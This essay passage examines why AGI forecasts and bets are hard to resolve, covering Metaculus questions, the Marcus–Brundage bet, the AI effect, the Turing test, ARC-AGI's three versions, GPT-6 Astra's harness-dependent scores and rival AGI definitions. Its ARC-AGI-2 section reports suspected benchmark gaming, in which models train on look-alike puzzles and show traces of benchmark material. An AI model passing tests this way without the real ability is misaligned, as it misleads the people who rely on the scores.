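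Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was one side's opinion rather than a ruling, and he wrote it before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. AI already looks close to succeeding at the video-game task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels in its unfamiliar games, though only in a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning. The Minecraft run, however, gives reason to doubt that the model can quickly learn "almost any" game.

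According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. That forecast is hard to grade without a ruling on whether each task was solved.

The bet has a useful rule for tests that nobody runs. A task counts if it was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, such as $1 million of computation and ten weeks of a person's work. A similar rule might have let Metaculus settle the Montezuma's Revenge condition already. But the judges may then have to decide whether a project that nobody attempted would have succeeded.

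### The void persuasion question

A forecast can also go unresolved when the rating it depends on disappears. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, the danger that AI could change people's beliefs or behaviour, and the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and Epoch AI lists the question as having no result.

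A literal reader could have answered "no", because the rating never rose to high. The median forecast would then have had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for a "yes". But a "no" would have rewarded forecasters for an administrative decision that had little to do with how persuasive AI was.

Voiding the question was fairer, but it can distort a forecasting record. If companies tend to drop ratings that are about to embarrass them, an unusually large share of the voided questions would have resolved "yes". The remaining questions would then make risk seem to grow more slowly than it did. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped the rating for this reason, and one question isn't enough to show a pattern.

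### Why loose criteria don't solve the problem

All these faults come from criteria that were too specific, but looser criteria can make a forecast impossible to grade. The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an essay on whether anyone will be able to grade this forecast, Lee (2026) points out that the report doesn't define AGI. The report's grading is otherwise strict. It graded two of its ten forecasts from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It also requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check because AGI is undefined.

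Loose criteria need a judge whom people trust. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on agreement among "industry experts" to decide the outcome, and one trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the creator deleted their account, and traders argued about which test to adopt. Some wanted a Turing test, while others thought Turing tests irrelevant and preferred to ask whether AI could do a remote worker's job. Each proposal would have changed what people had already bet on.

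Precise criteria may let through a system that lacks the intended ability, as with Winograd schemas, or rule out one that has it, as with the limit on SAT training data. Loose criteria let a judge correct both errors, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as AI's progress.

### Better ways to write a question

A judging panel works best when it has little to interpret. Marcus and Brundage gave their judges broad discretion, but later narrowed some of the tasks. They specified that the obituaries should match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality. After a mathematician raised concerns, they limited the proofs to ones that rely on results already in computer-checked libraries, and set the target of 20 papers. "Pulitzer-calibre" has no such test, but judges could reduce the uncertainty by ruling on a few existing books before the deadline, so that both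 sides know the standard.

A question with several criteria depends less on any one of them, particularly if it doesn't require all of them. Suppose a question has four criteria. A system with the intended ability has a 90% chance of meeting each one, because it sometimes fails on a technicality, and a system without the ability has a 30% chance. If the criteria are independent, the results are as follows.

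| Conditions required | System with the ability passes | System without it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 66% | 1% |
| 3 of 4 | 95% | 8% |
| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 35% |

Requiring only three of the four conditions prevents most wrongful failures and allows few wrongful passes. By Mollick's count, such a rule would already have settled the weak Metaculus question. But real conditions are rarely independent. If all four are written tests, one improvement in language models may let a system pass them all without having the broader ability. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet required only two of its seven events, and most of the seven were written tests.

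A question should also have a rule for what happens if its test disappears. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* relies on a Turing test from the betting site Longbets, but accepts "an equivalent test" if the site no longer exists. Moderators decide unclear cases or declare the question void. It is safer to describe the test than to name its organiser, as Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) does, because anyone can then run it. In October 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question was May 2029.

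A benchmark's scoring can change while a forecasting question about it is still open. After a Manifold market opened on when an AI would first reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's organisers made the scoring more generous. The market's creator had to adopt the new rules because the data needed to apply the old ones weren't public. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the choice of harness can matter much more. According to an ARC Prize announcement that Marcus quotes, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in one harness and 99% in another. Both scores pass a 50% threshold, but with an 80% threshold the answer would have depended on the harness, which many question-writers don't specify.

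A bet's escape clauses need to be worded as carefully as its criteria. One reader offered to take the 2030 bet against Barnett and Besiroglu if it would be void should the major AI companies deliberately slow down. Another asked whether OpenAI had already triggered that clause by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and the first reader wasn't sure.

For the persuasion question, the organisers could have named a panel to apply OpenAI's last published definition of "high" risk if the company stopped giving ratings. But the panel might not have had enough internal data to decide, and the question would still have been void.

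## Why tests of intelligence are replaced after machines pass them

The Metaculus questions and the public bets had problems with their wording, but even a clearly written test can be replaced. After a machine passes it, people decide that passing doesn't show intelligence and move on to a harder test. A forecast of when AI would pass the old test may have been right, but it is no longer about what people want to know.

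### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in *Machines Who Think* (2004) as an "odd paradox". Other fields absorb AI's successes, which leaves AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. For example, reading printed text was once a central problem in AI and is now an ordinary feature of scanners and phones. In 2002, the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation.

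The best-known description of this pattern comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that he had been talking about intelligence, not AI. The difference matters because AI researchers can reasonably stop working on solved problems, but the definition of intelligence shouldn't depend on what machines have already done. If Tesler's version were literally true, no machine could ever be intelligent, and forecasting the date of AGI would be pointless.

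According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical when a machine acquires it. He thinks they do this to keep humans special. In the same article, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. That may be true, but they would have been judging by first impressions. People who have used AI for months have also seen where it fails, so they could have changed their minds because of experience as well as pride.

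### When it is fair to replace a test

Whether it is fair to replace a test depends on what people said about it before a machine passed. They may have said that passing is sufficient for intelligence, so any system that passes is intelligent, or only that it is necessary, so any intelligent system could pass. People who said only that it is necessary can fairly require more after a machine passes, just as a driving examiner can fail someone for ignoring a red light without having to pass everyone who stops at one.

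After a machine passes a test, people who called the test sufficient can fairly admit that it was a bad proxy if they have evidence that a system can pass it without the ability it was meant to detect. That evidence has to come from outside the test. Arguing that the test must be faulty because the machine can't be intelligent is circular. It is unfair for them to deny that they called the test sufficient or that the machine passed it.

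Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system has some broad ability. They expect 95% of systems with the ability, and 5% of those without it, to pass a certain test. If the system passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to 68%. Researchers then discover that 60% of systems without the ability would pass. The same result now raises the probability to only 15%, so it makes sense to look for a better test.

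The essay *Summits and Goalposts* adds a condition for the new test, based on the work of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Critics of AI who drop a test should propose another that measures what they think is missing, and predict how AI will do on it, rather than merely explain away each success. Astronomers made such a prediction when the orbit of Uranus didn't match Newton's theory. They proposed an unseen planet, calculated its position and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe had instead kept adding circles to the planets' paths, which explained old observations but predicted nothing new.

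### Chess and Go

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might even turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. But IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. Critics had good evidence that winning at chess didn't require general intelligence, because Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts.

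After an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He abandoned the test fairly, because he admitted his mistake. That mistake was also a reason to be less confident about the next ability that seemed to require general intelligence.

Many people thought that a machine would need general intelligence to win at Go. The game has far too many possible positions for the kind of search Deep Blue used in chess, and strong players often say they rely on intuition. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players. Its neural networks learned from human games and from games it played against itself, which was closer to how people learn than Deep Blue's search was. But it needed millions of games, and what it learned was useless for anything else.

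Games played in 2023 suggested that even champion-level programs could have serious gaps in their play at Go itself. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 against KataGo, another superhuman program. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board, a trick that a human player would easily have noticed.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the vague question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000, the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

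Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled trial of this kind and published it as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Almost 300 students and online workers took part. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. In some conditions, Jones and Bergen told the AI to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

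| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona were right only 27% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random. This easily met Turing's forecast, about 25 years after the date he predicted. Yet Scientific American notes that the result barely made the news.

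Jones and Bergen's other results are good evidence that the test is a poor measure of intelligence. ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements into questions, fooled judges slightly more often than the far more capable GPT-4o and came close to the 30% that Turing's forecast required. GPT-4.5 fooled judges twice as often when given different instructions, although its abilities hadn't changed. Jones and Bergen regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems rather than a direct measure of intelligence.

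A longer test with expert judges, like the one in Metaculus's 2022 question, would be harder to pass by using slang. But passing even that test isn't necessary for intelligence, because a very intelligent system might fail if its developers had trained it not to pose as human. Some people still stand by the original Turing test. In a Hacker News discussion of GPT-6 Astra started by the user intenex, one commenter wrote that the test had been their benchmark all their life and that they weren't going to move the goalposts now. That position is consistent, but Jones and Bergen's trial suggests that the test was the wrong benchmark.

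### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that chess and Go had failed as tests for a common reason. They measure skill, and a developer can produce almost any amount of skill at one task by programming in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In very simplified form,

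$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{skill gained} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

If two people reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours and the other after a thousand, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition, at least for games of that kind. AlphaGo was extremely skilled, but it also had a huge amount of experience. Chollet's standard for AGI is a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

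Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that each puzzle typically shows three coloured grids, each paired with the grid produced by applying a hidden rule to it. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that children normally have by age four, such as the idea that objects hold together. Each puzzle has a different rule, so practice on earlier ones shouldn't help much. Two people who tried the private test scored 97% and 98%.

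### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles between 2020, when GPT-3 scored 0%, and 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%. Specialised programs did better. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and the best entry had reached 55.5% by late 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, offered $600,000 for reaching 85%, but nobody won it. The foundation's report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

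OpenAI announced a solution the same month. A preview of its o3 reasoning model scored 75.7% within the $10,000 computing limit of the foundation's public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. The extra computation roughly halved the number of errors. Chollet called the result "surprising" and wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI.

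The foundation's evidence had therefore been much weaker than it thought. The prize was for open-source programs that ran within a tight budget, so the lack of a winner was little evidence of what a large company could do. The o3 that OpenAI released a few months later was less impressive than the preview. According to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, it scored 41% or 53% on the first version of the benchmark, depending on how long it reasoned.

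Chollet had a good defence against the charge that replacing ARC-AGI-1 broke a promise, since he had said repeatedly during 2024 that passing the test would not prove a system was AGI. He also accepted that o3 had the ability the puzzles were meant to detect. But in January 2025 he called them the simplest possible test of that ability, a month after the foundation had told contestants that whoever eventually built AGI was probably already thinking about the puzzles. Both statements can be true, but people use the term "AI effect" for this kind of shift, in which a test seems momentous before a machine passes it and basic afterwards.

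### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation's less controversial reason for a new version, given in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), was that it needed a harder test to keep driving research after o3's result. It released the new version in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but more complicated rules. Some puzzles require several steps, and in others the solver has to infer what a shape symbolizes. People needed about five minutes for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and at least two solved each one.

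The released o3 scored no more than 3%. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers had reached 54% (ARC Prize, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

By then the foundation suspected that models had found a way around the test. A company can prepare for the private puzzles without having them. It can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few of the private ones would be truly unfamiliar. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company interview excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

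The foundation's evidence came from the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of colours or ARC-AGI, but it wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. It had clearly trained on material about the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score. The evidence therefore justifies a new test, but it isn't strong enough to dismiss the progress on the old one.

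### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of ARC-AGI, released on 25 March 2026, replaced static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, the mouse or both, but gets no instructions. They have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in harder levels. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four abilities that the games are meant to test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing goals, and planning. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The foundation kept 110 of the games private and made them different from the 25 public ones so that training on the public games would help less.

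The scoring follows Chollet's definition closely. If a human baseline player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap for very efficient play. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because an AI might finish an early one by luck.

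At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the results as 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The 100% therefore means that humans as a group can solve every game, but a typical person would score lower. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the players who finished a level, and anyone who took 50% more would score 44%.

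AI still did badly, with the best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how later models failed. The models identified what a single action did but didn't work out the general rule, or they mistook the game for a familiar one. Sometimes they finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, gave Battleships and Pac-Man as examples of the games that models confused with the ones in the test.

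### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September, just over five months after the launch, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize published that score alongside the 62.7% that the same model scored with a different harness.

In the standard harness, a model starts each turn with only the notes it has chosen to write. GPT-6 Astra wrote very compact notes, in a shorthand it invented for each game, to record where objects were and which moves it still planned to make. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and condenses it when it gets too long. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at several reasoning-effort settings.

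| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved. Its scores in the standard harness therefore probably varied widely more because of how well it kept notes than how well it could learn a game. People remember what they were thinking as they play, so the higher score is the better comparison with humans. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model is tested the same way.

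Many reports mixed up scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The improvement is very large in either harness. It was from 7.8% to 62.7% in the standard one and, according to an estimate of Sol's score that intenex quotes, from about 30% to 99.9% in the one that preserves reasoning.

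The foundation originally refused to use any harness for its official scores. It had found that a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% in a version of one game but left it at zero in another. A score from a harness like that mainly reflects how clever its designers are. Preserving a model's reasoning is different, because it adds no knowledge of the games and helped GPT-6 Astra in nearly all of them. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score, a rule change that came after a machine did well but that favours the machine.

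Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for all three versions of the test.

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
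| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The list doesn't specify the harness, so small differences in score mean little. But Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved more than four fifths of ARC-AGI-2 and almost none of ARC-AGI-3. This is the best evidence that the foundation was right to replace ARC-AGI-2, because it shows that a model can do very well on that test and still be unable to learn a simple game that many people finish in a few minutes.

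ARC-AGI-3 may have a similar weakness. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on an index of knowledge, programming and reading from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. GPT-6 Astra therefore made a very large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but none on a broad test of other abilities. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games, and the foundation had warned that such training might inflate scores.

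### What the test's designers expected

The foundation had treated passing its games as necessary for AGI, but had never said that passing them would prove AGI. In the Push to Talk interview, which took place before GPT-6 Astra, the game designer Lukas Donkers said that saturation wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that AGI certainly hadn't arrived as long as AI couldn't solve the games. Kamradt called this a falsifiable claim. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which published the foundation's data on 458 human players, said that AGI didn't exist yet and that "this dataset is the receipt".

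After GPT-6 Astra's result, the foundation called the model a major advance but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the test's games are small, with rules that never change and definite solutions, while the real world is complicated and open-ended. This was consistent with its earlier position, since it had never said that passing the test was sufficient for AGI. But the result removed its main argument that AGI hadn't arrived.

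The designers' forecasts were less accurate than their logic. The foundation had expected AI to need far more actions than people even when it finished a game, but GPT-6 Astra needed 52% fewer per level on average. Donkers had predicted that only a completely new kind of system would succeed, and that a big company wouldn't succeed by spending more money and computation. A big company, OpenAI, did succeed, but it hasn't revealed enough about GPT-6 Astra to show whether the system contains a new idea.

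Chollet came closer. He wrote that when the foundation released the games, he had expected a leading model to saturate them in about a year, depending on how hard companies targeted them, and that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. Pixel Magazine reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI, but his post, as a commenter copied it into the Hacker News discussion, covers only the benchmark and gives no date for AGI. AI Fire's *François Chollet just halved the AGI timeline* reports that he had earlier moved his AGI forecast from ten years away to five because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. Saturating one benchmark in half the expected time doesn't mean that AGI will take half as long, especially if companies were targeting the benchmark.

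### The case against the critics

People who think AI is already generally intelligent complain that critics keep changing the tests, but their stronger complaint is that critics treat every failure as important evidence and every success as irrelevant. By their account, critics said that a score under 1% on the games showed AI was far from AGI, but after it scored 99.9%, they said the games were too simple to show anything.

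The critics' best reply is that passing is a necessary condition for general intelligence, so failure rules it out while success only leaves it possible. But the rule for coherent revision limits this reply. Suppose a critic gives a 10% chance that a model has general intelligence, expects with 80% probability that it will fail the games, and would lower the chance to 2% if it did. For the weighted average over both outcomes to remain 10%, a pass has to raise the chance to 42%. Critics who don't raise their estimate at all after a pass weren't really using the test as evidence, and those who were must raise it more the more confidently they predicted failure and the further they would have lowered it after one.

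Chollet did move the goalposts, but he changed only how he measures intelligence and has kept the same definition since 2019. By the standard in *Summits and Goalposts*, this is fair, because each version of his test came with a new prediction that AI could prove wrong. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Gary Marcus and others for moving the goalposts, but the criticism doesn't fit Marcus very well either. He and Brundage set out the ten tasks of their bet in December 2024, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he referred to the same tasks in September 2026. It also notes that the executives who declared that AGI had arrived didn't specify a test.

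In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. For its next version, ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Most people can't make scientific breakthroughs or design better AI systems, so failing such a test would not show that AI lacks an ability ordinary people have. To show that Chollet's condition has not been met, the foundation needs new tasks that most people find easy and the best models can't do. GPT-6 Astra's setbacks in Minecraft suggest that some such tasks may still exist.

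## Competing definitions of AGI and what depends on them

Chollet judges an AI by how efficiently it learns new skills. Most other definitions of AGI set a level of performance instead, but they differ on which tasks count and which people the AI has to match. A system can therefore qualify under one definition and fall far short under another. Until April 2026, the definition also affected how long OpenAI would have to share its revenue with Microsoft.

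### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, only the results matter, not how the systems produce them. But it leaves out most of the details needed to test whether a system qualifies. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Physical work may or may not count, and the AI might have to outperform an average worker or a very good one.

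The economy also changes. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the work people still do better becomes a larger share. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a common forecasting threshold that avoids this problem by using the jobs of a fixed year. To meet it, AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers adopt it.

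Marcus raises a different objection in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*. Companies could replace every job, one at a time, with a separate specialised program. This might satisfy the charter's wording, which refers to "systems", although none of the programs would be general.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, has separate scales for breadth and performance. A system is narrow if it does one kind of task and general if it does a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the six levels of performance. Level 0 is no AI, and an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, for example, counts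 as virtuoso narrow AI.

DeepMind defines a competent AGI as one that matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which is close to what people usually meant by AGI. It grades autonomy separately, so a system that acts only when instructed can still qualify. Such a system probably wouldn't qualify under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by DeepMind researchers, proposes measuring breadth across ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory, learning and social cognition. The researchers would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, then report the share of people each system outperforms on each faculty. Nobody can do this properly yet because good tests are scarce for several faculties, including attention and learning.

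The sample consists of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels used skilled adults. This can make a large difference. The median adult can't program, so an AI could easily beat the median adult at programming and still be much worse than the median programmer.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. Each ability is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

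| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

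The trend in the total score doesn't show when the last requirement will be met. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But the score for storing long-term memories didn't rise at all, and a system with full marks for everything else would score 90% without being able to remember the previous day's work.

The 100% threshold may also be stricter than the definition it is meant to represent, because the hearing tests include keeping a musical beat, which some well-educated adults can't do.

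Marcus's own definition, from May 2023, covers any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who helped introduce the term AGI, approved the definition. It has no scoring system. Around the same time, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis offered Elon Musk a bet based on concrete tasks. Some of these tasks reappeared in the later bet with Brundage, but working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen did not.

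Marcus also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition with 32 others. It deliberately leaves out physical skills, so an AI without a body could score 100% on it and still fail one of the tasks Marcus had proposed two years earlier.

### One system under each definition

Suppose a company releases an AI in an economy where half of all wages pay for work done on computers and half for physical work. The AI outperforms people at 80% of the computer work, measured by wages, and at none of the physical work. It can work alone for several days.

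The AI matches the median skilled adult on 70 of 100 cognitive tasks and the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 40. It learns an unfamiliar tool within a session, but needs ten times as much practice as a person and remembers nothing the following week. About one in 30 of its reports contains an invented fact, compared with one in 200 of a careful professional's.

On the Hendrycks scale, it gets the full 10% each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. It gets 8% each for working memory, vision, hearing, and speed, 5% for retrieving memories, and 0% for storing them.

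| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, counting all work | No | It outperforms people at 40% of work |
| OpenAI's charter, counting only cognitive work | Yes | It outperforms people at 80% of work |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, competent AGI | It matches the median skilled adult at most tasks, but isn't at expert level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It scores 77% |
| Marcus's 2023 wording | No | It is much less reliable than a person |
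| Chollet | No | It learns much more slowly than a person |

Even these verdicts depend on interpretation. A strict examiner might say that a system which forgets everything hasn't learned a new skill, and so isn't a competent AGI. The system fails the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it would pass under Fortune's (2025) paraphrase, which adds the word "cognitive" by referring to economically valuable "cognitive tasks".

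Suppose engineers make the AI perfect at storing long-term memories and change nothing else. Its Hendrycks score rises to 87%, but it still does only 40% of all work. If they instead build robots that let it outperform people at a quarter of physical work, its share of all work rises to 52.5%. That could satisfy the charter, but its Hendrycks score stays at 77%. A forecast that uses the charter's definition of AGI therefore depends heavily on robotics, while one that uses Hendrycks and colleagues' definition depends on memory. Two forecasters using different definitions could agree about progress in both fields and still give dates many years apart.

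### Why disagreement grows as AI improves

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that these differences once mattered much less. People could imagine AI progressing smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a human, or from a preschooler to someone with a PhD. An AI that improved in this way would meet most definitions of AGI at about the same time. Real AI systems have very uneven abilities, so they may meet some definitions long before others.

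AI can meet two definitions of AGI years apart if the abilities they require improve at different rates. Suppose one definition requires a score of 80 in mathematics, another requires 80 in long-term memory, and both scores start at zero. If both rise by ten points a year, AI meets both definitions after eight years. If mathematics rises by 20 points a year and memory by five, AI meets the first definition after four years and the second after 16.

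Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When researchers adopted the term, existing technology was so far from every definition that the term pointed in a clear enough direction. Today's AI is inside the cloud, beyond some definitions and well short of others. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has similarly compared progress towards AGI to approaching a region with vague boundaries. Travellers 500 kilometres from a mountain range can agree on how far away it is without agreeing on where it begins. Once they reach the foothills, they may disagree about whether they have arrived.

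Better AI can therefore increase disagreement even if everyone accepts the same test results. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. A new benchmark record may do little to resolve such disagreements.

Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most senses. She recommends that people name the specific change they expect and why it matters. Examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips without human help.

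These milestones are easier to discuss because each has a different consequence. Fully automated research could greatly accelerate AI progress even if robots remained clumsy, while AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses. But even with more specific names, the milestones still need resolution criteria. Like the definitions of AGI, "as adaptable as people" doesn't specify which people or which tasks.

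Uneven progress may not be the only cause of the confusion. One of Toner's readers blamed people who deliberately stretch the definition of AGI because they benefit from announcing success. The two explanations are compatible, since a company whose product already meets some definitions can more easily choose a convenient one.

### Definitions that move up and down

OpenAI has described AGI in several ways that set very different standards. When it announced Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote that it would be like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. That is a much higher standard than the charter's, because most economically valuable work doesn't require such exceptional skill. OpenAI's *Our vision for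 the future of AGI* gives a third definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

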